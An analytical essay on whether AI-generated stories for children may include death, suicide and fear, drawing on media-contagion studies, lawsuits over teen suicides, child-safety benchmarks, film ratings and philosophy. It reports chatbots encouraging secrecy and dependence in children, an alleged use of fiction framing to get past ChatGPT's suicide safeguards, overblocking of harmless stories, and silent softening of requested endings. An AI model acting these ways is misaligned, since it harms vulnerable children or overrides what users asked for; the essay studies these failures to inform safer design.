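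The evidence about suicide methods is more direct. *Towards the Influence of Media on Suicidality* (Guinovart, Cobo and colleagues, 2023) reports that overdose cases at hospitals rose by 17% in the week after the British hospital drama *Casualty* showed an overdose. A fifth of the patients said the programme had influenced their decision. News coverage seems to have a similar effect. After reports of a celebrity's suicide, suicides rise by 8% to 18% overall, and suicides by the same method rise by 18% to 44%.

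### Stories about getting through a crisis

A story about suicidal thoughts can also help. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute*. In *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation* (2022), Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues combined six randomised trials in which vulnerable people saw or read about somebody who had come through a suicidal crisis. Their suicidal thoughts fell by 0.22 standard deviations relative to those of people who got material on another subject. That would put the average person in the story group below about 59% of the control group. The trials followed people for four weeks at most and found no clear change in their willingness to seek help.

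Only one of these experiments seems to have included many teenagers under 18. In *Effects of suicide prevention videos developed by and targeting adolescents*, Braun, Till and colleagues (2021) showed 299 people aged 14 to 19 one of two short videos. In one, a 17-year-old boy described his suicidal crisis and how he got help, and in the other he talked about food and fitness. The first video reduced suicidal thoughts by 0.09 points more than the other on a six-point scale, but the difference was no longer significant four weeks later. Participants' intention to seek professional help was still somewhat higher.

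These were mostly personal accounts, and Bridge and colleagues note that nobody had tested the same idea in fiction. The nearest evidence is a survey Romer describes about the second season of *13 Reasons Why*. Vulnerable viewers who watched the whole season were less suicidal afterwards than people who hadn't watched it, while those who stopped partway tended to do worse. They may have stopped because they were already upset. Even so, the survey is a reason to avoid cutting off a distressing story after a child has seen the opening, as some filters can.

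If a fifteen-year-old asks for a story about a boy whose friend has died by suicide, the evidence supports leaving out the method. It gives weaker support for two other rules, that the death shouldn't achieve anything, such as revenge, and that asking for help shouldn't be shown as useless. *13 Reasons Why* showed the method, a death that achieved something and a request for help that failed, so we can't tell from its effects how much each one mattered. The story could still include the funeral, the boy's anger at his friend and the evening he tells his sister that he has had similar thoughts, all of which a ban on the subject would exclude.

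### How an AI story differs from a book

An editor reads a children's book before it is published, and every child gets the same text. Writers on *Hollyoaks*, a British youth drama, once changed their scripts after working with the Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity. Nobody can check a story this way when a model writes it at bedtime for one child, so even a rare mistake can reach the child before any adult has seen it.

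AI can also write a story about its reader. In Braun and colleagues' experiment, the video helped partly because viewers identified with the boy, and studies of harmful portrayals suggest that identification also increases the risk. I infer that a story whose heroine has the reader's name, school and troubles might do more good or more harm than a novel, but none of these studies compared a personalised story with an ordinary one.

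Unlike a novel, a conversation with a chatbot has no fixed end and can continue all night. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues thought streaming might be riskier than weekly television because viewers can watch a whole series at once, but they didn't test this. Most of the evidence on long private conversations with chatbots comes from individual court cases.

Some chatbots clearly address children in ways that no book can. KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* quotes a reply from Character.AI to a simulated lonely ten-year-old: "I'd choose you every day. No judging, no leaving, ever." The chatbot also promised to keep her secret. A character in a novel might make the same promises, but he couldn't answer the reader's next message. The reply shows what the app can produce, though not how a real child would respond over several months.

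### The lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT isolated him from his family and became his "suicide coach" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). OpenAI denies causing his death, saying that he had been at risk for years and that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025).

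The Next Web's *OpenAI open-sources teen safety policies for developers amid mounting lawsuits* reports, citing court filings, that ChatGPT mentioned suicide more than 1,200 times. OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. Both sides' figures could be right, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline a hundred times and still continue a conversation it should have stopped.

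No court has yet decided who is right. In January 2026, a San Francisco judge grouped the Raines' case with 12 others (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 cases (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

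In an earlier case, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character and carried on a romantic relationship with him. The judge let most of her claims proceed. Garcia had also sued Google, and both companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict on what caused his death.

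Both companies changed their products while the cases were under way. OpenAI introduced parental controls, age prediction and its rules for under-18s. In November 2025, Character.AI ended open-ended chat for under-18s and offered them Stories instead, a feature in which users choose characters, a genre and a premise, and then make choices as the plot develops. Lawsuits and bad publicity gave the company reasons to act quickly, so its decision isn't independent evidence that Stories is safe, but it does show that a company can restrict companionship without giving up stories.

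### What the safety tests measured

The KORA benchmark covers three age groups: 7 to 9, 10 to 12 and 13 to 17. AI models write the scenarios, play the child and judge the replies. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that the average model failed in nearly half of the scenarios. The median score was 75% for Anthropic's models and 13% for Mistral's. Telling a model that it was talking to a child of a particular age raised its score by an average of 26 points.

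That headline figure covers much more than danger. Some of the lowest scores were on cheating (16%) and on making children too dependent on AI to think for themselves (14%). Models also did badly on emotional attachment (27%) and mental health (28%), which are closer to the subject of the lawsuits. A chatbot may deserve to fail for writing a pupil's essay, but that failure has no bearing on whether it should tell a child a story in which a wolf eats a grandmother.

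KORA also tested 11 popular apps and judged 47% of 1,144 conversations failures. Seven apps coached a supposed child on getting closer to a man in his twenties. Most apps handled explicit sexual abuse and hate speech well but did worse on manipulation, attachment and privacy. Stricter filters for violent or frightening words would probably do little to fix these weaknesses, because a chatbot can encourage a secret friendship in gentle language.

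The 500 prompts in *CAREBench* read as if they came from either a vulnerable child or somebody who wants to exploit one. Among seven models, failure rates ranged from 2.3% for Claude Fable 5 to 58% for GPT-5.4. Three AI models judge the replies, and an Anthropic model has 70% of the weight, which might favour Anthropic's other models. The panel agreed with parents about as well as parents agreed with each other, so it is probably a fair guide to how parents would judge. But a model that refused every prompt would get an almost perfect score.

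Common Sense Media's tests in 2026 found similar weaknesses in other products. Its researchers ran more than 2,600 searches on Google accounts set up for children aged 11 and 15, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests*. Google's AI answers missed or mishandled some signs of suicidal thoughts and recommended an eating-disorder helpline that had closed in 2023. Google called the queries contrived and said it couldn't reproduce the findings.

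### Did any of these failures involve a difficult story?

The published examples from these tests include no sad or frightening story that a child asked for and should not have received. That is weak evidence that such stories are safe, because the tests weren't designed to test this. KORA lists "terror-inducing narratives" as a risk, but its published summary gives no score for them. It also lists "infantilizing an older child", so a model could in principle fail by making a twelve-year-old's story too babyish.

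Fiction played a part in some of the failures, usually by disguising a request or forming the basis of a relationship. The Raines' complaint alleges that ChatGPT offered to discuss suicide methods if Adam was asking for a piece of writing, and that he used this to get around its safeguards. Some of *CAREBench*'s prompts similarly present a request for a script to manipulate a child as creative writing, and the judges have instructions to disregard that excuse. These examples justify OpenAI's rule that calling something fiction doesn't make restricted content acceptable, because the danger in the replies came from information that somebody could use outside the story.

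In another *CAREBench* prompt, a lonely child whose parents have taken away their phone asks the chatbot to play a character from a favourite show and to talk "like we're actually together in this story". Kimi K2 replied that the parents could not uninstall it from other devices, such as a school tablet, and that it would be waiting. A theme filter might miss this reply because it contains no death or frightening events, but a rule against encouraging secrecy or claiming to be the child's companion would catch it.

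To justify a ban on difficult stories with these cases, a company would have to show that the stories cause harm in a similar way. A two-page, third-person story about a dog's death doesn't isolate the child, encourage secrecy or teach a method. Stricter limits make sense if the child then asks to talk to the dead dog every night, because that relationship, rather than the dog's death, brings the situation closer to the cases in court.

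### When a dark story may be a cry for help

The best reply to this argument is that a company can't always tell when a child's request for a story is a disclosure about the child's own life. A thirteen-year-old who asks for a story about a girl nobody would miss might be doing a school assignment or writing about herself.

Invented numbers show how much such a request might reveal. Suppose that 5% of an app's teenage users are seriously distressed, and that 30% of them ask for a very dark story, compared with 10% of the others. The chance that a teenager who asks for one is distressed would be:

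(0.05 × 0.30) ÷ (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 14%

About one in seven would be in distress, which is too many to ignore. But a refusal would also turn away the other six and might teach the one in distress not to mention the subject again.

It would usually be better to write the story without describing a method, show somebody getting help, and then ask the teenager, outside the story, whether any of it is about them. For a seven-year-old, the app could suggest reading the story with an adult. In KORA's tests, how often a model suggested a trusted adult was the strongest predictor of its overall safety score, although some of the scoring rewards that suggestion. Asking after every ghost story would soon become annoying, and Common Sense Media's researchers say that not every mention of mental health calls for a crisis referral. But if the teenager has described a plan or said goodbye to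 people, the chatbot should stop the story and help them reach somebody immediately.

This still depends on noticing the signs, which current systems don't do reliably. In March 2026, Common Sense Media reported that testers who showed signs of suicidal thoughts in one chat with Claude could still get information about harmful substances in a new one. A request for a story in that second chat might look ordinary. A rule against usable methods therefore needs to apply to every young person's story, including the six who are fine, who lose very little by it.

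## How do film classifiers handle the same themes?

Film classifiers allow death and fear even in films for the youngest children, but limit how long, intense and bleak the frightening parts can be. AI rules could work the same way. Film classifiers also have decades of experience with the drawbacks, including inconsistent decisions, changing standards and parents who disagree.

### What the British ratings allow

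An age rating is a published judgement, made under stated criteria, that a work suits children from a given age. In Britain, most film ratings come from the British Board of Film Classification, or BBFC, an independent, non-profit regulator. Its guide to threat and horror sets these limits for the three lowest ratings:

| Rating | Threat and scary scenes | Tone and outcome | Age the board has in mind |
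|---|---|---|---|
| U (Universal) | Very mild | Reassuring outcome | Unlikely to unsettle a four-year-old |
| PG (Parental Guidance) | Neither prolonged nor intense | No separate rule | Should generally not unsettle a child of about eight |
| 12A | Moderate threat; horror neither frequent nor sustained | Some scenes may disturb, but the overall tone should not | Generally unsuitable for under-12s, who need an adult with them at the cinema |

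Violence follows a similar scale, from very mild at U to mild at PG and moderate at 12A.

Context can raise or lower a film's rating. Scenes are likely to get a lower rating if they are brief, clearly fantastical or broken up by comedy, and a reassuring ending helps. The board treats realistic threats more strictly because young people told its researchers that kidnapping and terrorism felt like things that could happen to them. This fits the evidence that older children fear believable dangers more than monsters.

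The BBFC rated *Puss in Boots: The Last Wish* PG even though its hero spends the film afraid of dying. Death appears as a large wolf with two sickles, and seeing him gives Puss anxiety attacks. The BBFC thought this might upset very young children, but noted that the scary scenes were short, that friends supported Puss and that the story ended well. It also thought the film's treatment of anxiety could be valuable for children. An app that followed Dozily's ban on frightening scenarios could not write this story for a twelve-year-old.

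The guide also shows why a rule against graphic content isn't enough. The distributor of *The Batman* (2022) asked for a 12A. The film has very little blood, but the board gave it a 15 because it dwells on victims' fear and stays bleak throughout.

One of the BBFC's guiding principles is to let a film reach the widest audience that suits its theme and treatment. Rating a gentle film 12A is therefore a mistake, as is rating a terrifying film U. The child-safety benchmarks for AI have no equivalent rule against being too strict.

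### *Watership Down*

The animated film *Watership Down* (1978) follows a group of rabbits looking for a new home after developers destroy their warren. One rabbit chokes in a snare with blood foaming from its mouth. The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) rated the film U in 1978 and again for video in 1987, when an examiner argued in a report that it might move children but "could not seriously trouble them once the spell of the story is broken". Many complaints followed over the years, according to the BBFC's *Watership Down* case study. The BBFC kept the U rating for a 2013 DVD and changed it to PG in 2022.

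The film had not changed between *Watership Down*'s 2013 and 2022 releases, and the BBFC described its violence in almost the same words both times. The board's description of the threat changed much more, according to its record of each release. In 2013, it listed "moments of mild threat" and references to upsetting events. In 2022, it listed scary scenes, a distressing vision of fields running with blood, and rabbits trapped and dying in tunnels. Even the "mild" threat listed in 2013 is more than the current guide allows at U.

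The board raised the film's rating to keep it "in step with societal standards", according to BBC News' *Watership Down given new PG rating with language and violence warnings*. That reason is based on adults' opinions, and the board's account of the change mentions no study of children who had watched the film. Four-year-olds probably didn't become easier to frighten between 2013 and 2022. Complaints can show that the film upset some children, but not how many.

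Newspaper critics mostly seemed relieved. The Week's article *Watership Down* quotes one who said the film had "menaced our children" for 45 years. The film scholar Catherine Lester is more sympathetic. In *Watership Down was never supposed to be a children's film*, she points out that the director never meant it for children and that many viewers were profoundly affected, not just traumatised.

The new rating has little practical effect, because a child of any age can still watch a PG film without an adult. After 44 years, the complaints led to a clearer warning for parents, who still decide whether their child watches the film.

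### A questionnaire instead of an overall judgement

The Dutch system, Kijkwijzer (roughly "viewing guide"), relies less on an examiner's overall impression and more on a questionnaire. The film and television industry set up an institute, NICAM, to run it in 1999. Academics, including the communication researcher Patti Valkenburg, developed the questionnaire from research on media violence and on how children's fears change with age. Kijkwijzer now has a category for all ages and thresholds at 6, 9, 12, 14, 16 and 18.

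Broadcasters and distributors employ their own coders, whom NICAM trains. A coder never chooses an age. The coder answers questions about what the film contains, and the answers produce an age for each of six subjects. As Kijkwijzer's explanation of the method sets out, the highest of these becomes the rating:

rating = max(violence, fear, sex, discrimination, drugs and alcohol, coarse language)

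The highest score sets the rating, so a film that scores 6 for violence, 9 for fear and "all ages" for everything else gets a 9. Scoring fear separately from violence is an advantage. But a film's calm tone and humour can't offset one high score, and a comforting ending can lower the rating only if the questions cover it.

*Evaluatie NICAM* (Mulder, van Mil and colleagues, 2020) evaluated NICAM's classification system on behalf of the Dutch government. Every year, NICAM tests its roughly 300 coders on a film or television episode. It also checks a sample of real classifications against its own.

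| Agreement with NICAM's classification | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders who classified the test correctly | 74% | 63% | 85% | 77% |
| Cinema films | 100% | 100% | 87% | 93% |
| Television programmes | 90% | 92% | 90% | 86% |
| Video on demand | 67% | 87% | 71% | 89% |

Mulder and colleagues conclude that the classifications are reliable. That seems fair for most actual classifications, but in 2016 more than a third of trained coders failed the test and had to retake it. Specific questions seem to reduce disagreement without removing it. The workers who judged fairy tales for *PG-STORY* answered a much broader question and agreed with each other less, though the two measures aren't directly comparable.

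Public complaints reveal few of these mistakes. In 2018, NICAM's check found 14% of television classifications incorrect, but complaints led to changes in only 29 of that year's 8,092 classifications, or 0.36%. Some of the errors may have been too minor for a viewer to notice. Even so, an AI company that receives few complaints about its stories can't conclude that its rules are working.

The evidence on validity, meaning whether the ratings measure possible harm, is weaker. NICAM's own scientific committee declared the questionnaire valid in 2019. NICAM also compares its ratings of 48 films a year with those in Germany, Britain, Austria, Denmark and Sweden, and has found broad agreement. When a Dutch rating differed, NICAM reviewed it and kept it every time. But classifiers in all six countries could share the same mistaken idea of what frightens a six-year-old. A stronger test would measure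 whether children below a film's rated age have more nightmares after watching it than children above that age.

### Less public ratings in the United States

The Motion Picture Association, the trade body of the major studios, issues the American ratings (G, PG, PG-13, R and NC-17). A panel of parents watches each film and votes on its rating. The association keeps most of the parents' names secret to protect them from pressure. Kirby Dick hired a private investigator to identify them for his documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* (2006).

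The association publishes its rules, but they are general. For example, violence in a PG-13 film should not usually be both realistic and extreme or persistent. The association also gives parents a short reason for each rating. Melon Farmers, a website that follows film censorship, records the reason for the R rating of the 2025 *Spinal Tap* sequel as "language including some sexual references". The BBFC gives a similar reason, but often also describes the scenes behind it. A parent whose child is afraid of dogs could learn from the *Watership Down* record that a dog attacks the rabbits, which they couldn't learn from a phrase like "mild violence".

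### Consultation, appeals and disagreement

The BBFC revises its guidelines every four or five years after a public consultation. It spoke to 12,000 people in 2023, and they were more concerned about screen violence than before, according to *On-screen violence is of increased concern for UK audiences* (2024). NICAM has an advisory committee that includes parents and teachers, but people from the media industry run its governing board, apart from an independent chair. Mulder and colleagues questioned whether this gave enough weight to the public interest.

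Dutch viewers have the clearest way to challenge a rating. Anyone can complain to NICAM, which can ask the company to correct a mistake within three working days. Unresolved cases go to a complaints committee, which can fine the company, and then to an appeals committee. In Britain, a distributor can ask for a new decision or, for video, appeal to a separate committee. Local councils can also overrule the board's cinema ratings. American film-makers can appeal to a panel made up mostly of other people in the film business, two-thirds of whom must vote to overturn a rating.

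British film ratings have become stricter for some films and looser for others. *Return of the Jedi* went from U to PG and *Jurassic Park* from PG to 12A, while *Raging Bull* received a lower rating, according to Dark Horizons' *"Jedi," "Jurassic" UK Ratings Are Raised*. Disney's *Snow White* (1937) originally got a British certificate that required an adult to accompany children under 16, but it is now rated U, with "very mild scary scenes and threat". Countries can also disagree for decades about the same film. Sweden first released *Snow White* uncut in 1992, according to Film Stories' *Snow White vs the BBFC*.

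Some parents disagree with ratings or don't use them. In a 2017 Dutch survey, 94% of parents called Kijkwijzer's age advice fairly or completely reliable, but only 60% said they often or always agreed with it. About one in eight never used it. Parents may reasonably trust a rating as general information and still think it is wrong for their own child. British parents are more satisfied. By the BBFC's own figures, 87% agree with its decisions all or most of the time.

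### A fox cub on the ice

Suppose a short animated film has this plot. A fox cub follows his mother across a frozen lake, and the ice breaks. She pushes him to safety, goes under and doesn't come up. He waits until morning, when an old badger tells him that his mother has died and takes him home. In spring, the cub warns a younger fox to keep off the ice.

Under the British criteria, this would probably be a U. The danger is short, the death happens out of sight and the cub ends up safe with someone who cares for him. The closest precedent is *Bambi*. The BBFC's entry for it lists "very mild threat, violence, upsetting scenes" and notes that the audience hears a shot but doesn't see the mother die. The BBFC's entry for a 2025 live-action version lists "mild threat, upsetting scenes", which fits a PG better. The board regards animation as less powerful than live action, which may explain the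 difference.

A harsher treatment of the same plot would raise the film's rating. If the mother struggled in the water for several minutes while the cub screamed, the film would probably be a PG or a 12A. If he also spent the winter alone, blaming himself, and the film offered no relief, the bleak tone could make it a 15.

A summary would be a poor basis for any of these decisions, and a child's one-line request contains even less information. In *Content Warning*, a post for New Zealand's Classification Office, Caitlin (2023) retells *Bambi* as the story of a boy whose mother is shot in front of him in gruesome detail. The retelling exaggerates, because the death is off-screen. The office rates the film G, for general audiences.

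Some families may need more guidance than a mild rating provides. Australia's classification board gave *Bambi 2* a G and called its content "very mild in impact". The children's media organisation ACCM considers the film suitable from age seven, but recommends parental guidance for sensitive children because a parent dies.

### The same limits as an AI rule

The BBFC's reference ages for its three lowest ratings are conveniently close to 4, 8 and 12. An AI rule for stories in which a parent dies could use the same steps:

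| | Age 4 | Age 8 | Age 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Very mild and over in a few sentences | One tense scene, followed by relief | Several tense scenes, but not throughout |
| Death | Out of sight; the story says "died" | May happen in view, without describing injuries | May happen in view and at greater length, without dwelling on injuries |
| Grief | The child character is sad and somebody offers comfort | Sadness may last; any guilt gets a clear answer | May include anger, guilt and unanswered questions |
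| Ending | Safe and cared for | Safe, but may still be sad | May be sad or unresolved, but not hopeless throughout |

Three instructions would apply at every age:

- If the request includes a death, keep it, and don't bring the dead character back.
- Leave out any method of killing or self-harm that a reader could copy.
- Let an adult who knows the child choose a gentler or a stronger version.

The first two rows and the last row adapt the British criteria. The plain word "died" and the answer to guilt are based on findings by clinicians and developmental psychologists about young children's misunderstandings. Nobody has tested the combination, so a company should treat it as a draft and test how children respond to it.

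A version of the fox story for a four-year-old could keep the plot but cover the night on the ice in a single sentence. An eight-year-old could read about the cub calling for his mother and wondering whether he was too slow, as long as the badger tells him that the ice was too thin for anyone. In a version for a twelve-year-old, the badger might not know what to say.

Words like "tense" and "dwelling on" are vaguer than OpenAI recommends for a classifier's policy, but the BBFC's guide often uses "generally", "may" and "should". Its examiners can interpret these words by comparing a new film with earlier ones. Several versions of the fox story could provide similar points of comparison for interpreting an AI policy.

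### Before anyone has read it

A BBFC examiner sees the whole film, including the ending, before classifying it. If an app shows a story to the child as the model writes it, the child reads about the ice breaking before the app can check whether the cub reaches safety. To apply a rule about endings, the app would have to generate and check the whole story before showing any of it. An interactive story has no ending to check in advance, because the child decides what the cub does next.

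Cost is another difference. NICAM spent an average of €91 per classification in 2018, on top of what the companies paid their coders. That is reasonable for a film that thousands of children will watch, but not for a bedtime story with one reader, so an app has to rely mostly on software, with people checking samples. Complaints are also less useful for AI stories, because a corrected film rating helps later viewers, but a corrected AI rule comes after the story's only reader has finished it.

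An AI rule is also stricter than a film rating with the same wording. Parents of a four-year-old who see a PG rating know the film might upset her, and they can still decide to watch it together. An app that refuses to write anything above its age-4 column removes that choice. It could instead offer the adult the fox story with a line of British-style advice: "A parent dies. Brief danger on ice. The cub is safe at the end."

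## What values does overblocking express?

How strict a filter should be depends on how bad it is to harm a child compared with denying a child a good story. Companies seldom publish that comparison, but every filter implies one, which readers can work out with simple arithmetic.

### The decision a filter makes

Suppose a filter has to pass or block a story. Let *p* be the chance that the story harms the child, *H* the size of the harm, and *B* the benefit the child loses if the filter blocks a harmless story. Passing the story has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *B*, because the child loses something only if the story was harmless. Blocking is therefore right when:

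*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

which rearranges to:

*p* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If the harm is nine times as bad as the loss (*H* = 9, *B* = 1), the threshold is 0.1, so the filter should block stories with more than a 10% chance of harm and pass the rest. Other invented values give very different thresholds:

| What the story might do | *H* | *B* | Block if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach a suicide method that the reader could copy | 999 | 1 | 0.1% |
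| Cause weeks of nightmares | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| Cause a tearful bedtime | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Cause a tearful bedtime, when nobody counts the benefit | 1 | 0 | 0% |

When *B* is zero, any risk justifies blocking. No story is free of risk (a story about a picnic could upset a child who is afraid of wasps), so a filter that followed this rule strictly would block every story.

A company can set *B* to zero without anyone deciding that stories are worthless. If a safety team counts only the harmful stories its filter lets through, stricter settings can lower that count but never raise it, so the team has no reason to stop tightening the filter. A developer who relied only on MinorBench, which treats a higher refusal rate as better, would have the same problem. OpenAI's training formula avoids it in principle because it multiplies safety by helpfulness, so an unhelpful reply scores lower.

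The same calculation can be used to infer a company's values from the threshold it prefers. In the earlier example, the strict threshold stopped 6 more harmful stories and 140 more harmless ones than the loose threshold. A company that prefers the strict one is treating letting through a harmful story as at least 23 times as bad as blocking a harmless one (140 ÷ 6).

The formula is limited because it puts a nightmare and a death on the same scale, although many people would say that no number of good bedtime stories could justify a child's death. A company needs a separate threshold for each kind of harm, which it can't set with a single score for "unsafe" text.

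The chance of harm also differs between children. Suppose that 5 children in 100 are anxious and have a 50% chance of being badly frightened by a story, while the others have a 1% chance. The average risk is about 3.5%, so a filter with a 10% threshold would allow the story for everyone, including the anxious children. If the company set the filter to protect the anxious children, it would also block the story for the other 95. A more accurate classifier wouldn't solve this without information about the child.

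Nobody has measured these risks for written stories, so any threshold used in practice is partly a guess. This makes the values behind the guess more important.

### Reasons for a low threshold

The most obvious value is precaution. When a harm could be permanent and nobody knows how likely it is, waiting for complete evidence may be reckless. For example, most teenagers lose little from OpenAI's new limits on what they can learn about weapons, and the harm those limits are meant to prevent could be a shooting.

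Precaution is a much weaker reason to ban sad stories. The likely harm from a gentle story about a dead dog is an upset child, whom an adult can usually comfort. Blocking such stories also has unknown risks. A child who hears only stories in which the dog recovers might be more confused when her own dog dies. The evidence is thin both for that and for the claim that gentle written stories cause lasting fear. We can't use precaution to choose between these risks without some estimate of how large each one is.

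A company might instead want to protect the most vulnerable child, as a school does when it bans peanuts because one pupil has a severe allergy. The school's rule is fair because the allergy could be fatal and the other pupils can eat something else. But vulnerable children may need opposite things from stories. An anxious child might be better off without a story about a dying mother, while a child whose mother has died might badly want one.

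Respect for parents is a stronger reason for blocking these stories. Many parents want to choose when and how their child first hears about death, and an app that raises the subject with a four-year-old takes that choice away. But this reason applies mainly when a child is alone with the app. If a father asks for a story about his daughter's dead dog, blocking it overrides the parental choice the rule was meant to protect.

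Philosophers also disagree about how far parents' authority extends. *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) ties parents' rights to the child's best interest and concludes that parents have significantly fewer rights than people generally think. On that view, a parent's wish to keep every sad story from a grieving child would carry some weight but wouldn't automatically settle the matter.

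### The company's own safety

A company may also block a story to protect itself. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists three goals: to release models that empower people, to prevent serious harm, and to keep OpenAI's "license to operate" by protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm". In March 2026, OpenAI restated the third goal without mentioning law or reputation.

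The licence-to-operate goal may still be in the current Model Spec, from October 2026. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report comparing that version with August's, describes an opening about models that are useful, safe and suited to the needs of users and developers. It doesn't list the licence to operate among OpenAI's changes, but that is only weak evidence that the goal survived.

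OpenAI explained in March that these goals should help resolve ambiguity about how to apply the Spec, but are not direct instructions to the model. A sad story for a child is an ambiguous case because the published rules barely mention it. OpenAI's approach therefore allows concern for its reputation to influence the answer, although there is no evidence that this has happened with stories.

A company's self-protection can be good for children, and some of the changes that followed the Raine and Garcia lawsuits were overdue. But a company may face a lawsuit and terrible publicity if a child is harmed, while a dull story may lose it part of a subscription, or nothing. *H* ÷ *B* can therefore be far higher for the company than for the child.

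News coverage adds to the imbalance. In *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, Bonifacic (2026) reported that Common Sense Media had found failures in five key areas. Those findings deserved attention, but a children's story weakened because a safety rule kept the dog alive is unlikely to make the news.

OpenAI also has values that count against overblocking. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* endorses intellectual freedom, including the freedom to create "without arbitrary restrictions". Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes the company's view that refusing to discuss a topic "is itself a form of agenda". According to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), the October 2026 Spec sets firm limits only where people need protection.

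In 2025, OpenAI relied partly on competition to limit overblocking in apps built by other companies, expecting developers with overly restrictive rules to do worse in an open market. This might work for adults, who notice when a tool refuses to help them. It is less likely to work for children's stories, because the parent pays, the child reads, and neither sees the story the model would have written under looser rules. A parent comparing two apps may even think the stricter one is better made.

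The October 2026 Spec contains a better argument against silent softening. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" puts its own judgement in place of the person's and risks paternalism. If a user asks for a story in which the dog dies, a model that brings the dog back to life because that seems kinder is doing this.

One of the Spec's examples suggests what to do instead. A user who once asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. According to 日本時事新聞, the model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception, rather than place the order without comment or flatly refuse. If a mother who usually wants cheerful stories asks for one about a funeral, a model could similarly ask whether she means to make an exception.

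The example is about an adult, though, and OpenAI now places its rules for 13- to 17-year-olds in the part of the Spec on minimising harm. A child's request doesn't automatically have the same authority as a mother's, and how much it should have depends on what a child is.

### Innocence, agency and an open future

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* says children pose a philosophical difficulty because they are people, with all that this normally implies, but are also young. People with different theories of childhood weigh these two facts differently, so they disagree about a sad story even when they agree about its effects.

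One old idea is that childhood is a time of innocence, which adults should preserve. Jean-Jacques Rousseau gave it an influential form in *Émile* (1762), where he wrote that children are naturally good and society corrupts them. He rejected La Fontaine's fables for children because he thought they would draw the wrong morals, and he made *Robinson Crusoe* his imaginary pupil's first book.

On this view, knowing about death or cruelty can itself be the harm, whether or not the child is upset. If learning about death too early counts as harm, a story about death is almost certain to harm a child who doesn't yet know about it, and studies of nightmares can't show otherwise. This may be why research on fear so rarely settles arguments about what children should read.

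Historians have questioned how natural the idea is. Philippe Ariès argued in 1960 that medieval Europe had no distinct idea of childhood, and that moralists and teachers later promoted the belief in children's innocence. Linda Pollock disputed much of his account in 1983, after reading hundreds of diaries and autobiographies that showed parents recognising childhood as a separate stage centuries ago. Whether or not Pollock is right, parents haven't always tried to keep death from their children. In the 1670s, Puritan families read James Janeway's *A Token for Children*, a collection of accounts of pious children who die young.

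Robin Bernstein argued in *Racial Innocence* (2011) that nineteenth-century American culture treated innocence as a quality of white children and denied it to Black children. A rule that assumes children haven't yet had certain experiences may similarly fit only the more fortunate children.

The idea still has reasonable defenders. Neil Postman, in *The Disappearance of Childhood* (1982), argued that childhood depends on adults keeping some things secret, and that television was revealing them to anyone who could watch. A system that answers any question a child can type would presumably have worried him more. A few years without much thought of death also have some value. But a seven-year-old whose dog has died is already past those years, and withholding the story can't restore them.

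Tamar Schapiro gave a different account in "What Is a Child?" (1999). Drawing on Kant, she argues that a child doesn't yet have an adult's settled principles for deciding which desires to act on. The child therefore can't fully speak for herself, and adults sometimes have to decide for her, but they also have a duty to help her become able to decide for herself. Schapiro thinks play matters because it lets a child try out ways of being a person before she has to commit herself to one.

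Schapiro was not writing about fiction, but her theory applies fairly clearly to a child's request for a sad story. An adult could refuse a seven-year-old, whose request doesn't have the authority of an adult's, but only in a way that helps the child become able to judge for herself. Reading about a girl who feels guilty when her dog dies, and wondering whether she should feel guilty, seems to be good practice for that. A story without the guilt offers less practice, and if a model changes the ending without telling anyone, the child has nothing to judge.

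Joel Feinberg considers the adult that the child will become in his essay "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980). *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), a later essay on his theory, explains that he distinguished two kinds of children's rights. Dependency rights cover what a child needs now, such as food, care and protection. Rights-in-trust are freedoms that adults hold for the child until she is old enough to use them. For example, a baby can't walk yet, but cutting off her legs would violate her right to walk later.

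Feinberg compared the adult's role to a trustee's. His theory most clearly supports restriction when the adult has to protect the child's future from the child's own choices. A fifteen-year-old who wants to read a working method of suicide isn't entitled to it, because using it would end every option he has. A chatbot that gradually replaces a child's friends might also narrow her future, though less permanently. Dependency rights provide a separate reason not to terrify a four-year-old, because she needs sleep and comfort now, whatever kind of adult she becomes.

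It is hard to name any future that a child would lose by hearing a story about a dead dog. The same is true of blocking the story, because the child will learn about death anyway. Feinberg's theory therefore supports a firm rule on methods but offers little guidance on ordinary sadness. He thought adults should generally encourage a child's inclinations as they emerge, so a child who keeps asking for sad or frightening stories has some claim to them.

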